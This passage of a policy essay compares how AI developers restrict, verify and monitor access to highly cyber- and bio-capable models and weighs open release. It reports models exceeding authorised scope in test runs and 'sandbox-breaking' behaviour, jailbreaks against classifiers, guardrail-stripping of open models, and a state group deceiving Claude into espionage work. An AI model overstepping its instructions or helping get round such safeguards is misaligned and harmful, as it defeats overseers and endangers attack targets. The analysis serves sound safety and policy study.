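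Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also raises the problem of stolen logins. A thief who logs in with a bank's account looks like the bank to the developer, so the developer may have to detect unusual activity on the account, which requires some record of its normal activity.

Even with records of past requests, monitoring can miss misuse. Twenty requests that each look harmless may still look harmless when reviewed together. A patient attacker can also spread a campaign over several months, by which time Anthropic will have deleted the early requests that weren't flagged. The independent model's 88% is better read as an illustration than as a forecast for any real system.

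### The Covered Model rule

Anthropic made record-keeping a condition of using Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. The rule applies wherever customers use these models, including through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (added on 9 June), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (31 August), and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November). The Fable models are on general release, while only approved partners can use the Mythos models. Customers can still use models that aren't on the list, such as Opus, under their existing terms.

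After the default 30 days, Anthropic deletes the records automatically, unless it needs them for a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. At the launch, it promised not to use records kept under the new rule to train models or for any purpose unrelated to safety.

The rule changed nothing for people on Anthropic's consumer plans, because the company already kept their conversations. It mainly affected businesses with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to allow retention in the part of their account where they wanted to use a Covered Model.

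Many regulated businesses found this difficult, and in September Anthropic made an exception. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications, and the makers of some products built on Claude can offer the same option to their business customers. The exception is an interim step toward Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which customers can hold the records themselves while Anthropic's automated systems search them for misuse. Fable's real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, for example after misuse.

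The exception weakens the safeguard that Anthropic had just called necessary. A large, well-known company is an unlikely attacker, but thieves have good reason to steal its logins. Until the new system is running, someone with a stolen login from an exempted company still has to get past the classifiers, but leaves no stored prompts for Anthropic to compare. Anthropic evidently thought this risk was tolerable for a limited time, which makes it harder to argue that it needs 30 days of records from every customer.

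### How OpenAI and Google compare

OpenAI also released a dangerous model to the public under safeguards. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Before the launch, OpenAI said it would at first limit the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers.

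OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from anyone the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This gives OpenAI an option between doing nothing and closing the account. The company also monitors all public use in which Astra operates tools, but it does so to detect misalignment, such as the model exceeding its instructions. That monitoring is not a check on what users are trying to do.

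The two companies differ most in how they treat business customers' records. OpenAI still offers approved customers ZDR in place of its usual 30-day logs. To end ZDR for a particular customer and model, it must notify the customer in writing. It can then store content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it, where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. Anthropic instead sets its rule by model and makes exceptions for customers.

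On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests while keeping zero data retention (ZDR). Automated systems examine related interactions in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any alert, which it can use to decide on enforcement, while the customer sees the full details. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the announcement with Anthropic's 30-day rule, but the difference narrowed a few weeks later when Anthropic announced its own system of customer-held records. Both companies now accept that checking requests one at a time is inadequate, and they are trying to compare requests without having their staff read the text.

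In a report on responsible AI, Google (2026) describes its practice in more general terms, as running from development to monitoring and fixing problems after launch. Google also separates general use from the riskiest cybersecurity work. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Gemini 3.8 Flash, like Anthropic's models, has a separate access tier for its most cyber-capable configuration. All three companies therefore combine general release with some withholding.

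### What real use reveals

Developers who favour general release also argue against withholding a model until it has passed more tests, on the grounds that some misuse only shows up once real people have the model. OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment." Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security* describes this as releasing a model carefully, observing how people use it, and improving the safeguards in response.

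Anthropic's experience gives this some support. By September it had seen substantial evidence, over several months, of attempts to misuse AI models for everything from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some of these attempts involved stolen business logins, which a tester working through a list of forbidden tasks is unlikely to use.

Tests before release are also small. Anthropic ran a private contest in which vetted outsiders tried to defeat Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Shortly before the launch, it had received about 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. A public contest against Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, had drawn roughly 100,000 attempts and produced two successes on individual tasks. The difference in results may be due as much to the number of attempts as to the safeguards.

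A supporter of withholding could answer that a developer can learn from real use without releasing a model to the whole public. Mythos Preview's worst behaviour emerged while Anthropic's own staff were using it. Vetted partners can reveal more problems of that kind, but their use is poor evidence of what criminals would do, because the vetting is supposed to keep criminals out. General release has an advantage for learning what hostile strangers will try.

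Developers may learn about a weakness too late, though. After Amazon researchers reported a way around one of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June, Anthropic had a new classifier ready by the end of the month. It blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also produced more false positives in routine coding. A developer can repair a safeguard like this after a minor failure, but a repair would come too late if somebody had already used the model to make and release a dangerous virus. The argument for learning from experience is therefore much stronger for everyday cybercrime than for biological weapons.

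## The case for admitting only verified users

A developer often can't tell from a request for a working exploit alone whether it comes from a company's own tester or a thief. Similarly, a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question about a virus. Supporters of verification want the developer to find out who is asking, because in these fields a user's identity is often better evidence of intent than the question is.

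OpenAI moved toward verifying users in April 2026, the same month Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* describes a shift from restricting what models can do toward checking who gets the most sensitive abilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI reasons that the risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

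OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes two prompts. The first asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user but wrote the exploit for a verified defender. The second asked for a test of the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 refused even the verified defender, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialists, built a tool for the test. Neither prompt contained evidence that the user had permission, so OpenAI relied on what it already knew about the user.

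A hypothetical example shows how much a check can achieve. Suppose 10,000 people want help writing exploits, and 100 of them are attackers. If the check admits 80% of the honest applicants and 5% of the attackers, 7,920 honest users get in along with five attackers. The proportion of attackers falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,600. In general:

odds that an admitted user is an attacker = odds before the check × (share of attackers admitted ÷ share of honest applicants admitted)

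So a fairly crude check can help a lot, as long as attackers find it much harder to pass than defenders do. But this one also turns away 1,980 honest people, and the five attackers who get in face fewer safeguards than they would with the public model.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's most capable model for cybersecurity. In April OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also added GPT-5.4-Cyber for users with the highest level of access. This version of GPT-5.4 refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled software without the source code.

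Since August the programme has had two main levels above ordinary use, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By late 2026 they worked as follows.

| Level | Who can apply | Intended work | Newest models with fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nobody needs to | Secure coding, code review, patching | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking patches | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
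| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Penetration testing (authorised mock attacks), writing exploits | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Daybreak Red with separate approval | Organisations with Red access | The same | GPT-6 Cyber, as well as the other Red models |

Blue users can also use GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, but with the same safeguards as everyone else. An independent researcher can therefore pass every check and still have to choose between the newest models and fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working on giving Blue users access to Astra with fewer refusals.

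The gap between Blue and Red access is large for the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models answered requests for tasks such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red access, answered 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, answered 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. The test doesn't measure the quality of the answers, and Blue users can still get help with much ordinary defensive work.

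At first, higher access mostly gave users a model that refused less often. OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be significantly more skilled than GPT-5.5. It also trained GPT-5.6 Cyber to be better at certain tasks, but the results were mixed. The model beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits but did worse on a test that included writing vulnerability reports. GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, is a clearer advance. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, it outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Mistakes in vetting do more harm as this gap in skill grows.

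An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, have a paid plan and verify their identity. They also need a physical security key, a small device they must have with them to sign in. OpenAI disables passwords and codes sent by email or text message on these accounts. Organisations describe their security work and the staff or projects that will use the models. In May, OpenAI let them attest that their own sign-in system resisted phishing, instead of having each employee enrol in its account-security scheme. Checking an attestation is harder than making one, but a false one would give OpenAI a reason to end access.

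Approved users can't resell their access, build it into a product or let outsiders use it. They may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI offers a separate partner programme for companies that want to serve customers.

OpenAI also restricts access where it can't see how people use the model. In April it warned that its more permissive models might not be available with zero data retention, especially through other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose of a request. Daybreak approval still doesn't include zero data retention. Projects that have zero data retention and use GPT-6 Cyber must also use Private Safety Processing, which searches customer-held records for patterns of misuse.

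### Anthropic's programmes for security and biology

Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, the less restricted configuration of Fable 5.2, only through two verification programmes, one for security and one for the life sciences. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two configurations' test scores differ because of tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. How much of the model a person can use therefore depends on whether they have been verified.

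The security programme has had three tiers since October. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and confirming suspected flaws. Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply with a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and exploit development, and is only for organisations, with at most 75 users each. Specialized Access allows up to 25 people to test systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic reviews every application for that tier with the US government.

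Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the evidence that Red Team applicants need. A testing firm can show, for example, a recent public credit for finding a flaw or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm with neither must show at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference or similar document. A company's own red team must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation gives some evidence that the testers have permission, which an identity check alone can't provide.

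Defenders can also benefit without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model toward harmful work. A product can instead run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a list of suggested patches. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, does this for customers on its Enterprise plan. A list of patches may be enough for a hospital, but a researcher developing a new way to test software will probably need more.

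Approval for security work doesn't relax the biology safeguards. Fable 5.1 still sends questions about life sciences research and development to an Opus model, although Anthropic has reduced unnecessary blocks on elementary biology and medical questions. Researchers who want to use the stronger model must join the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. By November, life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2.

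OpenAI has also restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences. *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists it alongside Claude Mythos among models that companies restrict because of dual-use risks. Separately, OpenAI describes a special access programme that gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use biology. The company considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and intended use, and requires a service agreement.

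These biology programmes have good reason to depend more on the institution than Defense Access does. A careful laboratory can supervise its staff and control dangerous materials, which a passport check on one scientist can't do. Even so, a rate of 1 in 1,600, as in the hypothetical example, might be tolerable for website exploits but far too high for help with a pandemic virus.

### What monitoring remains after admission

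Verification usually reduces blocking more than it reduces monitoring. Everyone in Anthropic's security programme must accept data retention unless exempt, and by default the company requires human review of automated safety flags. Anthropic still prohibits activities such as extortion and the mass destruction of data at every tier. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation of its policies.

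OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Cyber's security tasks and checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has authorised. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. By default, customers can send API requests only from approved networks. Even for Red users, OpenAI limits requests that could cause severe harm to essential services.

Verified users are harder to monitor than the public because their normal work can look like an attack. Penetration testers routinely write exploits, which may be suspicious from an unknown user, so a classifier that flags all exploit writing will produce mostly false positives. The developer has to judge whether a particular tester should be attacking a particular target, and that may depend on a contract the developer has never seen. Verification helps by letting the monitoring system compare a user's behaviour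 with their approved purpose and named team.

The model can also exceed an honest tester's instructions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs without deployment safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The lower rate, about one run in 1,400, is still a concern because the model can write exploits and thousands of professionals take part in the wider programme. OpenAI therefore encourages customers to run a separate automated review of risky actions before the model carries them out.

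### Stolen logins and changed jobs

Someone who steals a verified account gets access without having to pass the check. If one in 1,000 of the 7,920 honest users' accounts in the hypothetical example were stolen, about eight thieves would have access, more than the five attackers who passed the check themselves. Account security therefore matters at least as much as the initial check.

Physical keys protect well against ordinary phishing because a thief can't collect one through a fake login page. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace API keys (the codes that let software use an account) at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys for that tier. Red Team applicants must also attest to background checks and organisation-controlled devices.

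Users who willingly share their access are harder to stop. They can give a colleague a key or run requests for a friend, and the group that got into Mythos Preview included a contractor's employee. Limiting the number of users helps, and organisations with Red Team or Specialized Access can add only people on the team named in their application. But the developer still relies on the customer to say truthfully who is on that team.

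A person's job can also change after the check. A penetration tester may join a different company, take up unpaid research or start working for criminals. Employers can revoke access when someone leaves, and keys that expire within a week limit the damage if an employer forgets. Individual accounts have no employer to revoke access. Further identity checks would only confirm that the user is the same person, so the developer has to notice the change from how that person uses the model.

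### Who gets left out

The fairness objection is that developers check what is easy to document, which favours large organisations in countries they know well. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only US organisations could get it, although the company said it was working with the US government to include partners abroad. A foreign biologist may have excellent publications that prove skill, but the developer wants to know about intentions and laboratory controls, which are harder to confirm in a country where it has no contacts and can't read the records.

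Money is a separate obstacle, and companies find it easier to remove. In August 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). But an ordinary subscription doesn't lift the biology safeguards, so a scientist who receives one may still be unable to use the best model for the work. The TIME article described by CSET, to which the centre's Steph Batalis contributed, also discusses who should govern such access. A US company working with the US government is awkwardly placed to judge whether a laboratory elsewhere is legitimate.

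Even within one country, an organisation's size can affect how soon it gets access. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Yet OpenAI first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and the early users of GPT-6 Cyber include Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red. Starting with big customers is defensible because each protects many people and has staff to supervise the work, but small organisations then have to wait and may be attacked before they get access.

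OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. Anthropic aims to decide Defense Access applications within two days, and that tier lets an approved individual use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. Its target for Red Team applications is two weeks, but reviews have taken longer because of high demand. In April, OpenAI's scheme was more open, as Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview only to its partners in Project Glasswing. By November, an independent researcher could get more from Anthropic's newest models than from OpenAI's.

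Vetting also slows down only the people who apply for it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. In November some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage to attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is strongest where an open model can already do the job, because refusing a verified defender then protects nobody. It is weaker for exploits that only the restricted models can write, because attackers can't get the same help from an open model.

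## The case for open release

Withholding, monitoring and verification all let the developer decide who can use a model and for what. Supporters of open release think that control is itself dangerous. They want developers to publish the weights, so that people can run a model without applying for access or sending their prompts to the company that made it.

Advocates of open release argue that restrictions slow down defenders and researchers more than determined attackers, who can use a stolen login or an older open model with its safeguards removed. They also argue that closed models give a few companies power over everyone who depends on them. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 cut off every user, whereas a bank running a downloaded model would have kept it. They object to monitoring as a form of surveillance, because a company that searches prompts for misuse also has to examine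 many innocent people's questions.

### The July 2026 letter

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration had been considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation.

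American companies responded on 24 July with an open letter. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports 77 signatories a few days later. A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), reports more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI also signed.

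The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that closed models aren't safe by default, because someone can breach or misuse them, they can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

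Some evidence supports open release. Hugging Face used open models to investigate its break-in after closed ones blocked part of the work. Outsiders can also test an open model on their own machines, as the security lab Irregular did for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which covers tasks from short technical puzzles to research on real targets.

The signatories also compare open models to open-source software, which supports most of the internet. The comparison is weaker for safety than for innovation. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers can release a patch that fixes it. When someone finds that an open model will help with a serious attack, they can warn people and the developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to install it.

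On privacy, the letter says only that open weights let organisations control their own data. That benefits companies that can run the model themselves, but few can run the largest ones. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, calculates that the weights of K3's successor take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Most users will therefore rent the model from a cloud company, which could log their prompts just as Anthropic does. They can at least choose a host they trust, though this also lets an attacker choose one that doesn't monitor use.

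The letter's request is also narrower than the general case for openness. Its signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to prevent a government ban, and considers that attempt reasonable after what happened to Fable 5. No signatory promises to publish its own best model, and Google and OpenAI still sell access to closed models. A company can oppose a ban on open weights and still think that publishing a particular dangerous model would be reckless.

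### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what people do with their copies. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported their accounts. If those people had been running a downloaded model, its developer would have had no accounts to ban and would probably never have known what they were doing.

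Safeguards inside the model don't make up for this, because people can remove them. On 25 May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety research group, published tests on open models from Meta, Google and others. Akerman, a law firm that summarised the results for its clients, says a free tool removed the protections in under ten minutes on an ordinary laptop. The altered models then responded to prompts about biological weapons and malware that the originals were designed to refuse. Google replied, in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), that this was a known technical challenge for all open models, and that it tests its own models rigorously before launch.

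The toolmaker counts more than 3,500 altered models made with the tool, with 13 million downloads in total. Such models are therefore easy to get, but the counts don't measure how many people use them for harm. Some users may just be tired of needless refusals. Removing a model's refusals also doesn't make it an expert. A model that can run on a laptop is much weaker than the ones developers withhold, so the tests are better evidence about how long safeguards last than about how much damage the altered models could do.

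Some open models will attempt harmful tasks even if users don't remove their safeguards. Before Moonshot published K3's weights, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated network.

The signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. An example shows how much it matters that a developer can't take a model back. Suppose a model will matter for five years, and its developer thinks there is a 90% chance that publishing it would do 10 units of good a year and a 10% chance that it would do 50 units of harm a year.

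| Decision | Result if publishing is beneficial (90%) | Result if publishing is harmful (10%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +50 | −250 | +20 |
| Host it for a year, learn which case is true, then publish only if beneficial | +40 | 0 | +36 |
| Host it for a year, learn nothing, then publish | +40 | −200 | +16 |

Publishing now looks worthwhile, but waiting is better if the developer learns something in the meantime, even without counting the benefits of the hosted version. If it learns nothing, waiting only delays the benefits of publishing. A year of hosted use might reveal a lot about a model's abilities but less about what people would do with it without monitoring. And if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, most of the harm in the table will happen whatever this developer does.

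### Marginal risk

That last point is the idea behind marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what is already possible:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the model − expected harm if it doesn't

If criminals use an open model in 100 attacks a year, but would have carried out 90 of them anyway with other tools, the release adds 10 attacks a year. A full assessment would also count the attacks that defenders prevent with the model.

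The idea shaped US policy in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA compared the risks of open weights with those of closed models and other existing technologies. It concluded that there wasn't enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act.

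How capable an open model seems depends on which models it is compared with. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing bodies, compares K3 with the best closed models and with GLM-5.2, previously the open model most capable at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. In a test of exploit writing, K3 never gained full control over what the target runs, the most serious result, while the best models did so on about 20 of 41 flaws.

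The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, and K3 seems to add nothing new compared with those models in that state. The public can't switch the safeguards off, so most attackers can only get a closed model that may refuse them and report them, or an older open model. K3 was a real improvement for an attacker over either of these. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

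Marginal risk can also mislead over time. If developers compare each new model only with the latest open one, every release may seem to add little risk, but many such releases can still make a very dangerous model available to everyone. The NTIA's plan to wait for evidence has a related problem, because much of the best evidence of misuse comes from developers' logs, and developers don't receive logs from downloaded copies. A lack of recorded misuse of an open model may only mean that nobody was able to record it.

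Official views have shifted since 2024. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, but a year later some of its officials were considering limits on Chinese ones. Governments have also started testing individual models. The assessment of Moonshot's K3 came out on 23 July, four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

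### Removing the dangerous ability first

A developer might avoid much of this dispute by publishing a model that never learned the dangerous skill. An attacker would gain little by removing such a model's safeguards. OpenAI took a version of this approach with its open GPT-OSS models, filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published it in early November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as training continued. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

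Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test that gives a model up to three attempts to write a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material left in | 90.5% |
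| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves about four tasks in five. The loss is small compared with the progress made since K3. The new training would have raised the score by 57 points, and removal reduced that gain by less than 10 points, about a sixth.

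This is probably because writing an exploit depends heavily on understanding code, and Moonshot wanted a model that was very good at code. A developer that removed everything useful for hacking might end up with a model that is bad at programming. The comparison also doesn't cover what happens after release, when anyone with enough computing power can train the missing material back in.

Moonshot said it didn't want to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," a more modest goal than making the model harmless. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, removal also kept K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model. An attacker who already had DeepSeek's model would gain little from K3.1 Pro on tasks like these, so by that comparison its marginal risk was low.

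The closed models are a more doubtful comparison because they come with classifiers and account bans, which a published model lacks. An open model can be less capable than they are and still be the best tool an attacker can use unobserved. Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that K3.1 Pro scored within a few points of the restricted Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, despite the removal.

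Removing dangerous knowledge may work better in biology, if that knowledge is easier to separate from the rest of what a model needs to know. Ethayarajh, a researcher quoted in The Irish Times, has doubts about the method in general, because a model that has never seen harmful material could be "naive" and fail to notice when someone is using it maliciously.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a post on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic has never called for a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He also agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some areas and give customers more control.

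Amodei thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones because developers can do little to apply guardrails or monitor use, and can't withdraw the models once they are released. Amodei also rejects the assumptions that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to develop and deliver.

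The biology argument seems right. It fits Shevlane and Dafoe's view that disclosure helps defenders most where they can fix the problem quickly and completely. The signatories' examples of defence come from cybersecurity, where their case is much stronger.

Critics see a commercial motive in Anthropic's position. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes the company as alone in defending a business model on which Google and OpenAI also depend. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic argued against government restrictions in June, when its own model was at stake. But many of the signatories also have a financial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. Amodei also opposed barring US businesses from using Chinese open models, arguing that legitimate businesses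 are unlikely to be the attackers. Such a ban would have protected Anthropic from competition.

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks even China might agree to them. The post mentions promising research on making open models safer, some of it by Anthropic. Under this proposal, the tests would determine whether a given open model is too risky. But an open model would need a harder test than a hosted one, because its users can remove its safeguards and its developer can't recall it after release. Testers would have to remove the safeguards first, and allow for the extra training and better tools that other people will add later.

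## Whether monitoring catches serious misuse

The developer of a hosted model can notice misuse and act on it, which is the model's main safety advantage over a downloaded one. It is hard to establish how often this works. Before release, developers pay people to attack the safeguards, and afterwards they publish accounts of the misuse they have caught. This evidence shows that safeguards stop many attackers and that monitoring finds some of the others, but it doesn't show what share of serious misuse gets through.

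### Attacks on the safeguards before release

Anthropic distinguishes task-specific bypasses, which get the model to do one prohibited thing, from universal bypasses, which unlock most or all prohibited cybersecurity tasks. An attacker with a universal bypass can cause harm on a larger scale because they don't need to find a new one for each task.

Roughly 1,000 hours of attempts in the public contest against Opus 4.8 described earlier produced no universal bypass. But participants in that contest and in the private one on Fable 5 couldn't run highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Attackers who pay for ordinary API access can do both, so the contests probably make the safeguards look somewhat stronger than they are.

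The UK's AI Security Institute got further when it tested the final version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers could get answers to single questions on topics like finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably make it finish a long one. They were still working when Anthropic released the model, and thought a modified attack might succeed. The institute cautioned that these times don't show how Fable 5 compares with other models, because the testing period was short and its staff had to adapt their methods.

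Other testers had mixed results. Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox despite safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, but took five days to adapt its bypass to the launch version. 10a Labs tried for about 20 hours to obtain ransomware and failed. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards.

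These test results are good evidence that Fable 5 is much harder to misuse for hacking than earlier models were, but weak evidence that a skilled team would still fail after a few weeks. The tests also measure only whether the classifier blocks requests. In real use, the developer might later search its records and find an account that got past the classifier, but the tests don't measure how often that would happen.

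Anthropic's safeguards block fewer requests on its newer models. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity bypass for Fable 5.1, which also had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early data showed about 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust, but the drop in blocks can't confirm that, because a classifier that had become worse at recognising misuse would also block less.

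People also disagree about what counts as a bypass. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced one shortly after the launch and that Anthropic denied it was real. Even undisputed figures can be narrow in scope. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the June classifier had a block rate of over 99%, but that figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic already knew about.

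### An espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a developer catching misuse. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at up to several operations per second.

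The sustained activity eventually alerted Anthropic in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began developing a system to detect such attacks earlier.

Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long it went unnoticed. Monitoring limited the damage, but the campaign lasted long enough for a handful of break-ins to succeed. The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams for later use, which Anthropic could not undo by banning accounts.

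### Biology and weapons

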